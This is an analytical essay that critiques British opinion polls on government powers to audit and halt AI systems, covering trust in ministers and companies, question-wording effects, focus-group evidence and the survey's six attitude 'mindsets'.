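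A few pollsters had tracked attitudes for years before the incidents. King's College London's July report found that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38% to 34%, according to a Greek article on the research, *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Opinion was already turning against AI before the break-ins became public, so a slightly more negative result in the autumn might only continue that trend.

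The wording of a question can also affect poll results more than several years of news. TechRadar reports that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found only 38% of British adults thought AI brings more risks than benefits, 14 points below the King's figure on what sounds like the same question. That gap is more than three times the rise between 2023 and 2026. The ONS may have offered a middle answer, such as "about equal", that many people chose.

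On 23 November, five days after the committee proposed its new regulator, YouGov asked whether human specialists or an AI program would be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan. Ministers can't learn from the answers whether the public wants anyone to be able to stop a dangerous system.

The best test of whether the events changed opinion on the powers would be to repeat Stone's forced-choice question word for word, with the same panel and weighting. The margin of error on the 78% was about 2.2 points, so the margin on a change between two such surveys would be about 3.1 points (2.2 × √2). Support would have to reach at least 82% for us to be fairly confident it had risen. Even then, the rise would reflect everything that had happened since December 2025. To separate the effect of the July break-ins from that of the September warnings, the pollster would have needed to ask the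 question in August as well.

A small change in total support for the powers could also hide a larger change in how strongly people prefer them. Only 22% of Stone's respondents had not already chosen the powers, and half of those were unsure, so the majority had limited room to grow. The share with a strong preference could grow much more, because people who had already chosen the powers could come to feel more strongly about them. If the break-ins had an effect, it may show up mainly in the 44% who strongly preferred the powers.

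## Trust in those who would hold the powers

Most people in the UK want the government to have powers to audit and halt AI systems, but don't trust its ability to control AI. In Stone's survey, 78% chose these powers over trusting the companies, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. On that question, 48% trusted the government "not at all", 31% "not too much", 14% somewhat and 4% a lot.

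At least 58% of respondents must have both chosen the powers and distrusted the government. At least 65% wanted the strong laws in Stone's broader question but distrusted the government to control AI.

### Why people might want powers for a government they distrust

This is less contradictory than it sounds. Someone who doubts that the police will catch a burglar can still want them to have the power to arrest one. And a person who trusts neither ministers nor AI companies, if given only Stone's two options, might reasonably choose ministers because she can vote them out.

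Distrust of ministers can even be a reason to want a law. Under voluntary safety management, much depends on whether ministers will press a company that refuses testing. A law could require inspections whether or not the minister of the day wanted them. But it would have to impose a duty to inspect, because officials can leave a power unused. By mid-October, for example, ministers had not used the power in the Crime and Policing Act.

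In Stone's survey, the people who trusted government least were the keenest on laws. He sorted the public into six "mindsets" according to how people think and feel about AI. The last column of the table gives the net favourability of independent regulators in each group.

| Mindset | Share of public | Trust government to control AI | Want strong laws | Independent regulators (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
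| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 3% | 96% | +13 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 10% | 90% | +21 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 10% | 94% | +44 |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 17% | 73% | +7 |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 38% | 74% | +34 |
| Market Optimists | 16% | 41% | 69% | +37 |

Support for laws was at least 90% in the three groups with the least trust and no higher than 74% in the others. Part of this pattern arises because Stone sorted people into the groups using their trust and worry. Worry may also explain both attitudes, because a person who finds AI frightening is likely to want laws and to doubt that anyone is in control.

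A similar pattern still appears when respondents are grouped by ethnicity rather than mindset. White British respondents were less likely than ethnic minority respondents to trust the government on AI (16% versus 31%) and somewhat more likely to want strong regulation (86% versus 79%).

### Trust in the companies

The public also has a low opinion of the companies. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives on regulation in ControlAI's January 2025 poll. In Stone's survey, 30% had a favourable opinion of AI companies, falling to 25% when the question used the phrase "US AI technology companies".

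The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of late 2025 found higher trust in technology companies, at 44%, according to Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog's copy of the institute's press release. The 44% and 9% figures can both be true, because someone can trust Microsoft to look after her email without trusting its chief executive to advise ministers on how to regulate the company.

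Stone cites the institute's figure of 59% for general distrust of government, which means at most 41% trust it. If the questions about the government and technology companies were similar, the public trusted the two about equally. Yet when Stone asked people to choose between giving the government powers and trusting AI companies, they chose government powers by almost eight to one.

So people probably have some other reason to prefer the powers, possibly that a company judging the safety of its own product has a financial interest in the result. A person can think OpenAI's engineers are excellent and still not want them to make the final decision on whether OpenAI may release a model. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes the institute's respondents as not very comfortable with companies setting standards alone, which fits this explanation. Almost nobody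 objects to companies testing their own models, as long as someone else checks the results.

But many people also doubt that the government would be impartial. Stone reports that 84% of respondents to the same Ada Lovelace Institute survey were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs above the public interest. Nuala Polo, who leads the institute's work on UK policy, told CIR Magazine that the government was "betting big on AI" and that the bet needed public trust to succeed.

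### Who people would make responsible

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey with the Alan Turing Institute, 58% of respondents said an independent regulator should be responsible for safe AI, and 58% said the developers should be. Respondents could choose more than one body.

Since 58% named a regulator and 58% named developers, respondents must have been able to give more than one answer. At least 16% named both, and the true figure could be much higher. NatCen's summary omits both the maximum number of answers and the 58% for developers. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that 58% had picked a regulator over the companies, when some of them had picked both.

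This also makes the change over time hard to interpret. In the institutes' first survey, in November 2022, an independent regulator was the most common choice, at 41%. The rise to 58% could mean that support for a regulator had grown, or that the second survey let people choose more options, which would have raised the figure even if nobody's opinion had changed.

According to NatCen, adults aged 18 to 44 leaned towards "company-led oversight" in 2024, while those aged 55 and over favoured the government or an independent regulator. In a 2022 survey, the youngest group, aged 18 to 24, was also the most likely to say that developers should be responsible.

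Younger adults may not want voluntary safety management, because "responsible" has two meanings. A 25-year-old who names the developers may want them to supervise themselves, or may think they should answer for what they built. Someone who holds the second view could also support a regulator that can fine developers. In YouGov's August poll about the break-ins, far more people blamed the AI company than favoured self-regulation. NatCen interprets younger adults' answers as support for "company-led oversight", but they fit the second meaning equally well.

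Answers also depend on which bodies a survey lists. Stone cites the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a survey of 3,727 adults in June 2025, as finding that a majority would make government, not companies, primarily responsible for safe AI. As he describes it, the survey compared government with companies, so someone who would have preferred a regulator would probably have chosen government as the closest option.

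### The focus groups behind Stone's explanation

Stone argues that people want the government to act because they think it is competent enough to control AI, but distrust it because they fear that the industry has too much influence over political leaders. If he is right, a government that stayed independent of the companies could gain the public's trust.

His main evidence comes from five focus groups, held over Zoom between 13 and 17 April 2026, with 48 participants. A recruitment firm, Roots Research, selected them using the survey questions that best predict which mindset a person belongs to. Each group lasted two hours, and participants received £50. Four groups were for particular mindsets, and the fifth was for women in marginal Labour seats who were thinking of leaving Labour.

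Several participants clearly agreed with Stone's explanation. Rory, an NHS clinician, said the technology industry had written Labour's position on AI. (All names are pseudonyms.) Nita, a civil servant in central government, described advisory bodies full of people from the leading AI companies and from think tanks those companies fund. Kate, a policy adviser, came closest to saying that the state can do the job: "institutionally, we can manage this, if we choose to".

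Other participants thought the government was not capable of the job. Margaret, a retiree, said, "I don't think that they can regulate anything", and wanted ministers to hand the power to experts. Nisha, an NHS data analyst, worried that the people who sign NHS contracts don't always understand the technology they are buying. Even Chioma, a policy researcher whom Stone quotes in support of his explanation, said that people must "demand that government become capable of making the rules", which implies that she thinks it is not yet capable.

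Stone also classified each participant by whether they thought institutions could still act on AI:

- 13 thought that action was possible and worth demanding.
- 9 thought that action would not come.
- 26 expressed both views at different times.

Thirty-five of the 48 doubted, at least some of the time, that anything would happen. The count doesn't show why, because Stone put people who thought it was too late in the same category as people who thought the industry had captured the system.

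Five groups can show what reasons people have and how they express them, but not how common each reason is. Stone calls the results illustrative. He also moderated the groups and did the coding himself, with an AI model as a cross-check, so no second researcher independently reviewed his interpretation.

The choice of groups is a bigger problem for this explanation. None of them was for the Disengaged Traditionalists or the Market Optimists, who together make up 40% of the public. Stone writes that the "professional rooms" kept reaching the conclusion about industry influence, but those rooms consisted largely of Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics, who make up 29% of the public. Professionals who have seen AI companies lobby the government may have an informed opinion, but it isn't necessarily why other people distrust the government.

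### Other reasons for the distrust

Stone's explanation doesn't fit the survey question well. Respondents said how much they trusted the government "to be able to control AI", which sounds like a question about ability. Someone who thought ministers competent but too friendly with the industry might still have answered "not at all", but it would be an odd way for most of the 80% to express that view. Stone gives a broader and more convincing account elsewhere in his report, where he describes people with low trust as assuming that the state is "too captured, too inept, or too distant".

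Some people may have answered "not at all" because they think nobody can control AI, or at least nobody in Britain, since most leading developers have their headquarters abroad. In their view, the government would still be unable to control AI even if it had better staff and fewer ties to the industry.

The finding that 84% feared the government would favour the technology sector is better evidence for Stone than his focus groups, because the sample was large and the question was about motives. If that figure and his 80% are both accurate, at least 64% of the public distrust the government to control AI and also fear that it will favour the industry. But respondents judged this fear by itself, and if asked, they might have been just as concerned that officials lacked the expertise to regulate AI.

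Dislike of politicians explains part of the distrust. In Stone's survey, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had a net favourability of −50, and the leaders of the two main parties of the right, Kemi Badenoch and Nigel Farage, had −31 and −32. The police were at +19 and independent regulators at +26, so people were not hostile to authority in general. Some of the distrust may have been specific to Starmer's government. Andy Burnham's government replaced it seven months after the survey.

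Distrust of politicians probably doesn't fully explain distrust of the government on AI, which was 21 points higher than the 59% who distrust the government in general. The two questions differ, and it is easier to trust a government in general than to trust it with something as hard as controlling AI. But that difficulty is itself a reason to think that doubts about competence matter.

On this evidence, people distrust the government on AI for several reasons, and Stone is too quick to rule out incompetence. Pollsters could learn more by asking everyone who distrusts the government on AI to choose their main reason from a list: the government is too close to the companies, it has too little expertise, politicians can't be trusted with anything, or AI is beyond any government's control.

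### Ministers or an independent regulator

Perhaps people would trust a regulator that didn't answer to ministers. Only 10% of the Pragmatic Sceptics trusted the government to control AI, but they viewed independent regulators more favourably than any other group did (+44). The Alarmed Populists rated regulators lower (+13), but still far above Starmer (−67).

Stone also played respondents a recorded argument for making AISI independent by law, with powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. On average, they rated its persuasiveness at 72.7 out of 100. The Alarmed Populists gave it 79, but they also gave 84 to an argument about copyright and 77 to one about long-term risks, so they may like any argument for restraining AI companies. None of the recordings proposed giving the same powers to ministers, so the ratings don't show how much the word "independent" helped.

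Stone infers from AISI's net favourability of −8 that the public wants an independent regulator rather than AISI as it stands, but 54% of respondents had no opinion of AISI. He was comparing a familiar category, which might remind people of the food or broadcasting regulators, with an institute most people had barely heard of. The low score is a reason to explain what AISI does before asking people whether it should have more power.

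"Government powers" and "an independent regulator" are different proposals, and the difference would matter most when a decision was unpopular. Suppose AISI's tests suggest that a new model is dangerous, and its developer is about to build a large data centre in a marginal constituency. A minister with the power to halt the model would have to weigh the danger against the jobs, and could be voted out over either. The head of a regulator would have a legal duty to judge the danger, and ministers normally could not tell the regulator how to decide individual cases. Some people would prefer that the minister decide, because voters can remove her.

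In practice, regulators and ministers often share powers. Financial regulators, for example, can use the Critical Third Parties Regime only on companies that the government has designated. The Commons committee's plan would also leave ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, and someone who distrusts ministers might want to know this before supporting it.

Pollsters often ask about government and independent regulators in the same question. The Ada Lovelace Institute's question about stopping harmful products referred to "the government or independent regulators", so people who would trust only ministers and people who would trust only regulators could both agree. Suppose that 40% of the public would accept a halt power only if a regulator held it, 15% only if ministers did, and 33% in either case. A pollster who offered both would find 88% in favour, although only 48% would accept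 ministers holding the power.

Stone's reference to "the government" is ambiguous in the same way. The difference is especially important when the public distrusts the government this much. A survey could put each version to a random half of its sample at little cost.

A regulator independent of ministers would not necessarily be independent of the industry. It would need people who understand frontier AI, and many of them work, or have worked, for the companies it would regulate. Hiring them would reassure someone like Margaret, who wants experts in charge, but Nita could then make the same complaint about the regulator as she does about the government's advisers. Refusing to hire them would avoid that complaint but leave the regulator with fewer of the experts Margaret wants. Rules on shareholdings and on how soon staff may return to the industry could limit the industry's influence, but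 they would also make it harder to recruit.

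## How question wording changes the answers

Poll questions differ in more than whether they mention ministers or a regulator. The table lists British questions close to the choice between legal powers and voluntary safety management, starting with powers over particular products and ending with limits on AI development as a whole. Where a pollster published only the share in favour, the "Against" column gives everyone else, including people with no opinion.

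| What people judged | Survey and date | Format | For | Against | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a product that causes or risks serious harm | Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2024 | Single proposal | 88% | Everyone else: 12% | |
| Power to halt tools found to cause harm | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | Single proposal | 89% | Everyone else: 11% | |
| No rollout until proved safe, even if slower | Ada Lovelace Institute, September 2025 | Single proposal, cost named | 89% | Everyone else: 11% | |
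| Power to prohibit the release of AI models | ControlAI, October 2023 | Single proposal | 70% | Everyone else: 30% | |
| Powers to investigate, audit and halt, or trust in companies | Stone, December 2025 | Forced choice | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| Strong laws, or trust in companies | Stone, December 2025 | Forced choice | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| Independent auditing before deployment | YouGov, August 2026 | Choice from a list | 42% | Not chosen: 58% | |
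| Close regulation of companies, even if slower | King's College London, April 2026 | Single proposal, cost named | Two-thirds | Everyone else: one-third | |
| Being responsible, or being fast | ITIF, 2024 | Forced choice | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Slowing the growth of AI capabilities | ControlAI, October 2023 | Single proposal | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | ControlAI, January 2025 | Single proposal | 60% | Everyone else: 40% | |
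| Pause, or continue for the benefits | Politico, September 2026 | Forced choice, benefit named | 51% | 31–40% | 9–19% |
| Pause until safeguards exist (37%), or stop (18%) | LBC, September 2026 | Choice of policies | 55% | Everyone else: 45% | |

The ranges in the Politico row come from Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report that gives the highest and lowest support for continuing across the six countries polled.

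These surveys differ in date and sample as well as wording, so the table is only suggestive evidence of why the answers differ. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable, because the same people answered both questions at about the same time.

### Adding a rival option

Support for a government power over AI may depend more on whether the power is conditional on harm than on whether the question offers an alternative. Support for stopping harmful products was 88% and 89% when people judged that power alone. When the alternative was trusting companies, 78% chose Stone's audit and halt powers, about 10 points fewer. But only 70% supported a power to prohibit the release of AI models, which was also judged alone and had no condition about harm.

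The wording of the opposing statement seems to matter a great deal. In another forced-choice question, Stone asked the same sample to choose between reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations that use technologies like AI, and supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists who develop AI, because they help the economy and national security. Respondents favoured reining in the billionaires and corporations by 63.5% to 27.1%. Since 85% had chosen strong laws over trusting companies, at least 12% must have chosen both strong laws and support for AI developers (85% + 27.1% − 100%).

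Both statements differed between the two questions, so the rival option may not explain the whole drop from 85% to 63.5%. Someone can want a strict AI law and still find talk about billionaires silly. But the industry's side was nearly three times as popular when its statement was about scientists and economic growth as when it was about trusting companies. The 43% to 39% result in the table fits this pattern, since people might also want speed for its own sake.

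This matters for the 78% because a minister defending the current approach would talk about faster diagnoses and new jobs rather than ask the public to trust OpenAI.

### Naming a cost or a danger

Slower development, the drawback pollsters mention most often, doesn't seem to put many people off. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 survey, 89% agreed with delaying products until they were proved safe, "even if" this slowed things down, while 82% supported mandatory safety tests when no drawback was mentioned. Delay is easy to accept for people who aren't waiting for a particular product.

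Naming a danger in a question probably raises support. The best British sign of this is that support was 18 points higher for the power to stop a harmful product than for the power to prohibit a model's release.

Support for a pause was 19 points higher in the German poll reported by Sonntagsblatt than in Public First's poll, taken within days of it. The first question emphasised danger and the second mentioned benefits, so we can't tell how much each wording contributed to the gap.

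### From one risky system to all development

A proposal loses support when it is widened from particular systems to the whole field, even within one poll. In ControlAI's polls, support was 13 points lower for slowing AI than for a power to prohibit releases, and 15 points lower for banning smarter-than-human AI than for banning AI that could escape.

These gaps are about half the 27-point difference between the 78% who chose Stone's powers and the 51% who chose Politico's pause. If the wider scope had a similar effect there, something else must explain the other half. The benefits mentioned in Politico's question are a more likely explanation than its later date, since YouGov reported in September that worry about AI had grown, which should have made a pause more popular.

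### How many people agree with anything

The classic research on acquiescence is about other subjects, but it gives some idea of how large the effect can be. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an American experiment on crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, and nearly as many in a separate group agreed with the reverse. The format must have produced at least one of these majorities.

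Jon Krosnick and Presser later reviewed many such experiments in *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010) and put the average effect at about 10 percentage points. Taking 10 points off the 89% who agreed that products should be proved safe would leave 79%. The effect tends to be larger when questions are difficult or respondents are tired, and questions about AI regulation are difficult for most people. Even so, the effect would have to be about four times the average to bring 89% below half.

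Acquiescence can't explain the majorities in Stone's forced-choice questions, but some people who don't care about the subject may pick whichever statement comes first. Pollsters deal with this by randomising the order. Stone says he did so for his recorded messages, but he doesn't say whether he did it for the paired statements. Suppose that the powers always came first and that 10 people in every 100 chose the first statement without thinking. Excluding those 10 people would lower support for the powers only from 78% to about 76% (68 out of 90).

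### A randomised test of three wordings

The best-controlled test of wording in Stone's survey is a question about how important it is for Britain to develop its own AI. The researchers randomly split the sample into three groups and gave each a different version. The first mentioned no other country, the second added "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third added "before China does".

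| Version | Extremely important | Very important | Total | Not very important | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other country | 25% | 28% | 53% | 7% | 9% |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 63% | 5% | 7% |
| China | 32% | 23% | 55% | 10% | 9% |

Stone doesn't give the size of each group. Equal groups would contain about 925 people each, but the heavy weighting would make each only as precise as a simple random sample of about 430. The margin of error on a difference between two groups would then be about 6.5 points, so the 10-point rise with the American wording is probably real, while the 2-point rise with the Chinese wording could easily be due to chance.

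A few extra words changed the result by about 10 points, although the proposal was still that Britain should develop its own AI. If a question about audit powers were equally sensitive to wording, two honest pollsters could report 70% and 80% support for the same policy.

Stone's claims about how small groups reacted are much less secure. He writes that the American wording raised the importance of British AI by 20 points among people who voted Green in 2024, and that the Chinese wording lowered it by 8. About 6% of the sample had voted Green, or roughly 55 people per version. The margin of error on such a difference would be about 18 points even if weighting didn't reduce precision, so the 8-point fall is very weak evidence of a real effect.

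A chart near the end of Stone's report seems to show this same test, but it is captioned as a test about "strong laws to regulate AI". Its percentages match the results on developing British AI, so the caption is almost certainly wrong. A reader who trusted it would think that mentioning America makes people want stricter laws, which Stone's experiment did not measure.

Stone also tried two versions of the statement about billionaires, one accusing them of expanding their fortunes at the expense of people's jobs and wages, and the other of using AI to control too much of people's lives and the country. When his six mindsets are weighted by size, support is about 63% for the version about wealth and 64% for the version about control, so changing the accusation made little difference overall. Stone writes that the version about control did slightly better among the most populist mindsets, but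 his chart shows the reverse for the Alarmed Populists, with 85% supporting that version and 91% the one about wealth.

### Asking the same people twice

The same people answered Stone's six policy questions twice, the second time after seeing information about how favourably the public views AI companies. Stone calls this an A/B test, though the term normally means giving different versions to two random groups. Net support for the audit and halt powers rose from +57 to +62, and the share who strongly preferred them rose from 43% to 46%.

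Answers to all six questions became more restrictive, by between 4 points on NHS data and 10 on copyright. Stone sees this as evidence that support for regulation deepens. But opposition to a national digital ID also rose by 5 points, a change that has little to do with the reputation of AI companies. People may have become warier in general after a long questionnaire about the risks of AI, or may have thought harder the second time.

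A third of the sample had also seen the version of the earlier question that was about relying on America. If the recorded messages came between the two rounds, respondents had also heard five arguments for government action on AI. No group answered twice without this material, so nobody can tell which part of the survey changed respondents' answers.

Respondents' net trust in important decisions made by AI hardly changed between the two rounds, moving by no more than 4 points in any of the six mindsets. Whatever happened between the rounds seems to have affected what people wanted done about AI more than how much they trusted it.

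### Moment-by-moment ratings

Stone played every respondent five short recordings in random order. While listening, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how persuasive they found the message. It started at 50, and they had to move it at least once every two seconds. They also gave each message a considered rating afterwards.

The message about an independent regulator began by comparing AI with railways and water mains. It then warned that companies were adding "risky AI tools" to the systems that handle wages, pensions and GP appointments. At 22 seconds, most groups' ratings were still in the low or mid fifties. The message then proposed legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, and between 30 and 42 seconds every mindset's rating rose by 11 to 18 points. The rating for the whole sample finished at 72.2.

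This is useful evidence that mentioning a halt power didn't put listeners off. Some people who chose Stone's combined powers could have wanted audits but disliked halting. If many did, the rating should have levelled off or fallen when the recording mentioned switching systems off. However, the proposal came right after a frightening problem, so listeners may have welcomed any solution.

A few words can change ratings a lot. In the copyright recording, the average rating rose by 11.6 points in eight seconds when the speaker said that using creators' work without permission was "robbery", a word that gives no information about copyright law or the proposed remedy. This was the steepest rise in any of the recordings.

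The slider results are also hard to interpret because people can react to what a message describes as well as to how persuasive it is. During the recording about workers, ratings from two mindsets fell below 50 when the speaker described global corporations replacing British staff. Stone says these listeners were rejecting that prospect and that the message was working as intended. But he treats low ratings for the recording about long-term dangers as a sign that the argument failed. That recording mentioned bioweapons and loss of control, and listeners may have disliked the idea of bioweapons just as they disliked the idea of losing their jobs.

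None of the five messages argued against regulation. The one closest to industry's position promised faster NHS care, growth and less red tape, but it also called for clear rules on the most serious threats. It finished at 68.7 on the slider, 3.5 points below the message about a regulator. Their considered ratings were 67.1 and 72.7 respectively. So when people didn't have to choose between them, a message about growth was nearly as persuasive as one about audits and off switches. Stone's finding that specific harms and remedies persuade people better than general optimism is plausible, but he tested only one optimistic message, and nobody heard a good case for leaving safety to the companies.

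### Calling the companies American

Respondents also said how favourably they viewed "AI technology companies" and "US AI technology companies". According to Stone, net favourability was −24 without "US" and −33 with it. Among the Hopeful Regulators, who use AI heavily and want rules, it fell from +38 to +6.

Stone writes that opinion worsened in every mindset, but in his chart the Uncertain Middle viewed the companies slightly less negatively with the American label (−33 compared with −39). It is also unclear whether each person saw one label or both. He calls this an A/B test too, yet elsewhere he says people judged the two descriptions alongside each other. If separate halves of the sample saw them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, as large as the gap itself. If everyone saw both, chance is a less likely explanation, but people may have answered differently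 because seeing both labels suggested that the difference was important.

Neither statement in the oversight question described the companies as American. Doing so might have reduced support for trusting them, but only 10% chose that option, so support could not have fallen much further.

### When job losses bring new jobs

A study of 24,493 people in 11 countries gives better evidence of how mentioning benefits in a question changes the answers. Social Europe (2026) reports that more than four in five people in the UK wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with about 60% in Italy and South Korea. Most of the countries were European, but the study also covered the United States. The article's summary gives the fieldwork date as spring 2024, but the main text also gives it as 2024 to 2025.

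The researchers then asked how strictly governments should regulate workplace AI that replaces workers, in three situations:

- The job losses bring the firm no extra profit.
- The job losses increase the firm's profits.
- New jobs appear alongside the losses.

Support for strict rules was highest when nobody gained from the job losses, lower when the firm made more money, and lowest when there were new jobs. The drop for higher profits is a little surprising, because many people might resent a firm that sacks staff to enrich its owners, but people seem to find job losses that benefit nobody even worse.

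In the situation with new jobs, the predicted preference fell below moderate regulation for everyone except people on the left, who were close to that level. The situation mattered at least as much as political ideology, the strongest of the personal characteristics the researchers examined. Social Europe describes British respondents as among the strongest supporters of regulation, but its text gives no separate British percentages for the three situations.

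The study is about jobs, so it doesn't measure how many people would change their minds about halting a dangerous model. But it helps explain why the industry's side did better in Stone's question about innovators than in his questions about trust. People can want a regulator and still want it to be lenient when AI brings benefits they care about. The article also doesn't report whether each person judged all three situations. If they did, the contrast between the situations may have encouraged different answers.

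### American evidence on audits after hearing both sides

None of these British surveys gave people a full set of arguments for and against audits before asking for their view. Researchers at the University of Maryland did this in the United States for the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), surveying 1,202 adults online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Experts from each side checked that the material was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest available.

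Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claims that too much caution would hurt innovation and that companies can deal with risks faster than governments. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing. When asked for their decision, 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, and 79% favoured a government test before release.

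At least 37% of respondents must have found an argument against the rules convincing and still favoured audits (59% + 78% − 100%). In America, at least, most people supported audits even after hearing about several drawbacks, which is strong evidence that support does not depend on being unaware of them.

The Program for Public Consultation's study had no comparison group that answered without hearing the arguments, so it can't show whether the debate raised or lowered Americans' support for audits. The final 78% could be a fall from 90% or a rise from 70%. The study also covered AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare, and frontier models raise different problems. Americans may think differently from the British about both government and AI companies, so the match between the 78% and Stone's figure isn't evidence that the two publics agree.

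### Is the demand for regulation an artefact?

Stone claims that the demand for regulation "is not an artefact of how you ask the question". He argues that studies with different methods and wordings all reached the same result and moved in the same direction.

He is right that the cautious side is larger. In every forced-choice question in the table, the more cautious option came first, although in 2024 it nearly tied with speed. Most people also supported halt powers when asked about them alone. These results came from surveys with varied sponsors and samples, and acquiescence is too small to explain the majorities. *What does the public think about AI*, which reviews research mainly from Britain and America, also finds general support for regulating AI and only low to middling trust in companies to govern themselves.

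Pollsters have found that people prefer legal powers to trusting companies, but they have not asked whether people would also prefer legal powers to AISI's existing voluntary tests, if those tests were described fairly and with their advantages.

The size of the majority depends on the wording. In Stone's survey, 85% chose strong laws over trusting companies, but only 63.5% chose reining in billionaires over supporting innovators, and adding a few words about America changed the answer to another question by 10 points. The finding that 78% of the public want audit and halt powers therefore means that 78% chose them over trusting companies. An equally fair question might produce 65% or 85%, so no single figure is the true level of support.

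Stone's evidence for a trend is the weakest part of the argument. He treats the 72% from the comfort question, the 89% who placed safety before speed in September 2025, and his own 85% for strong laws as a single series. If these figures measured the same thing, support would have risen by 17 points in about a year and then fallen by 4 in about three months. The changes in the questions explain these differences much more simply.

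Measuring a trend requires repeating the same question. The Program for Public Consultation repeated its American questions about decision-making AI after 17 months and found almost no change. Support for audits went from 77% to 78%, for tests before release from 81% to 79%, and for disclosure of training data to the government from 72% to 74%. British opinion may have changed more, but nobody had asked the public Stone's question about audit and halt powers before December 2025, so his survey can't show whether support for those powers was rising.

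## How firmly the views are held, and by whom

Ministers have more reason to act on majority support for audit and halt powers, whatever its exact size, if the supporters hold their view firmly. Firm supporters might choose the strongest answer on a scale, raise the subject unprompted, keep their view after hearing a good case against it, or let it affect how they vote.

British pollsters have mostly measured how strongly people answer. In Stone's survey, 44% strongly preferred the powers. He also asked people about their most important issues and how they would vote, but not whether AI would influence their vote. The best evidence on how views hold up against counter-arguments is still the American study in which most people favoured audits after hearing both sides. Stone asked about the powers a second time, but his respondents had just seen how unpopular AI companies were, so he did not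 test their views against an argument for trusting the companies.

### Strong views on a minor issue

When Stone asked which issues mattered most, 29% named the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits. The top four add up to 80%, so each person probably named only one issue, and we can't tell where the others would have ranked AI.

Even if 4% named AI and all of them strongly preferred the audit and halt powers, another 40% of the public would have strongly preferred the powers while caring more about something else. A government that breaks its promise of an AI law probably has little to fear from most of this 40%. Their views may also be easier to change than views on immigration, because few of them have had to defend their position in an argument.

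Stone thinks the low figure is misleading, because people encounter AI through the issues they do name. Algorithms set insurance prices, filter job applications and help decide which patients a doctor sees first. One of his focus group participants, a jobseeker called Dionne, was rejected before she had finished submitting her application and concluded that AI must have made the decision. Sophie, a youth worker, advised the others to browse for holidays in private mode so that websites couldn't use their data to raise the price.

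These are real grievances, but the participants had joined a two-hour discussion about AI, so they would connect their troubles with it more readily than they would at home. In one group, everyone agreed that a scenario about insurance pricing was already happening after the moderator read it out.

Even if Stone is right, audit and halt powers may not be a priority. Someone angry about surge pricing wants cheaper tickets, and consumer law might help her more than a regulator for frontier AI. The issue may have become more important to voters since the break-ins and warnings of 2026, which came after Stone collected his answers.

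### How Stone built his six groups

The six "mindsets" come from latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The analyst chooses the questions, and the software estimates which group each person most probably belongs to. Stone used questions about how concerned or excited people were about AI, whom they trusted, whether they thought AI was developing too fast, and who they thought would benefit.

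He took the idea from a long-running Yale University study of American attitudes to climate change, and most of the groups from an earlier survey in California. For Britain, he split the Californian "Disengaged" group in two. He chose the number of groups based partly on a statistical score that penalises unnecessary complexity and partly on how easy the groups were to interpret. Another analyst could reasonably have chosen five or seven groups.

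The Alarmed Populists are the most frightened, and 89% of them think AI is moving too fast. The Disengaged Traditionalists are mostly over 55 and have little direct experience of AI. The Pragmatic Sceptics tend to be middle-class and use AI a lot but dislike where it is going. The Hopeful Regulators use it just as much but divide almost evenly between excitement and concern. Most of the Market Optimists are men, and most are excited. About a quarter of the Uncertain Middle don't know whether they are excited or concerned.

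The table shows how each group chose between strong laws and trusting companies.

| Group | Concerned about AI | Have used AI tools | Strong laws | Trust companies | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 97% | 52% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 81% | 82% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 83% | 31% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 46% | 83% | 74% | 20% | 6% |
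| Uncertain Middle | 62% | 44% | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| Market Optimists | 27% | 81% | 69% | 24% | 8% |

Some of these comparisons are circular. The Alarmed Populists are almost all concerned about AI because Stone used concern to decide who belonged in the group. He also says that the groups predict people's views on policy better than age, sex or class does. This is unsurprising, since people who fear AI are likely to want laws on it.

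The answers on laws are more useful, because support for laws is not among the attitudes he lists as the basis for the groups. The Market Optimists are the best test because they are the group most relaxed about AI, and sorting people by their attitudes should exaggerate the differences between groups. They still preferred strong laws by almost three to one. They gave the recorded message about a regulator that could switch systems off a considered rating of 69 out of 100, compared with 75 for the message about growth.

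Opinion looks least firm among the Uncertain Middle. Only 10% of them would trust the companies, but 17% were unsure, and they gave the regulator message a score of just 61. A campaign against new powers might do well to start with this group, though it is only 11% of the public.

Stone writes that the only real variation between the groups is in intensity. The question about laws can't show this because it didn't measure how strongly people felt, and the groups' results ranged from 69% to 96%, which is a fairly large variation. He doesn't publish the groups' answers on the audit and halt powers.

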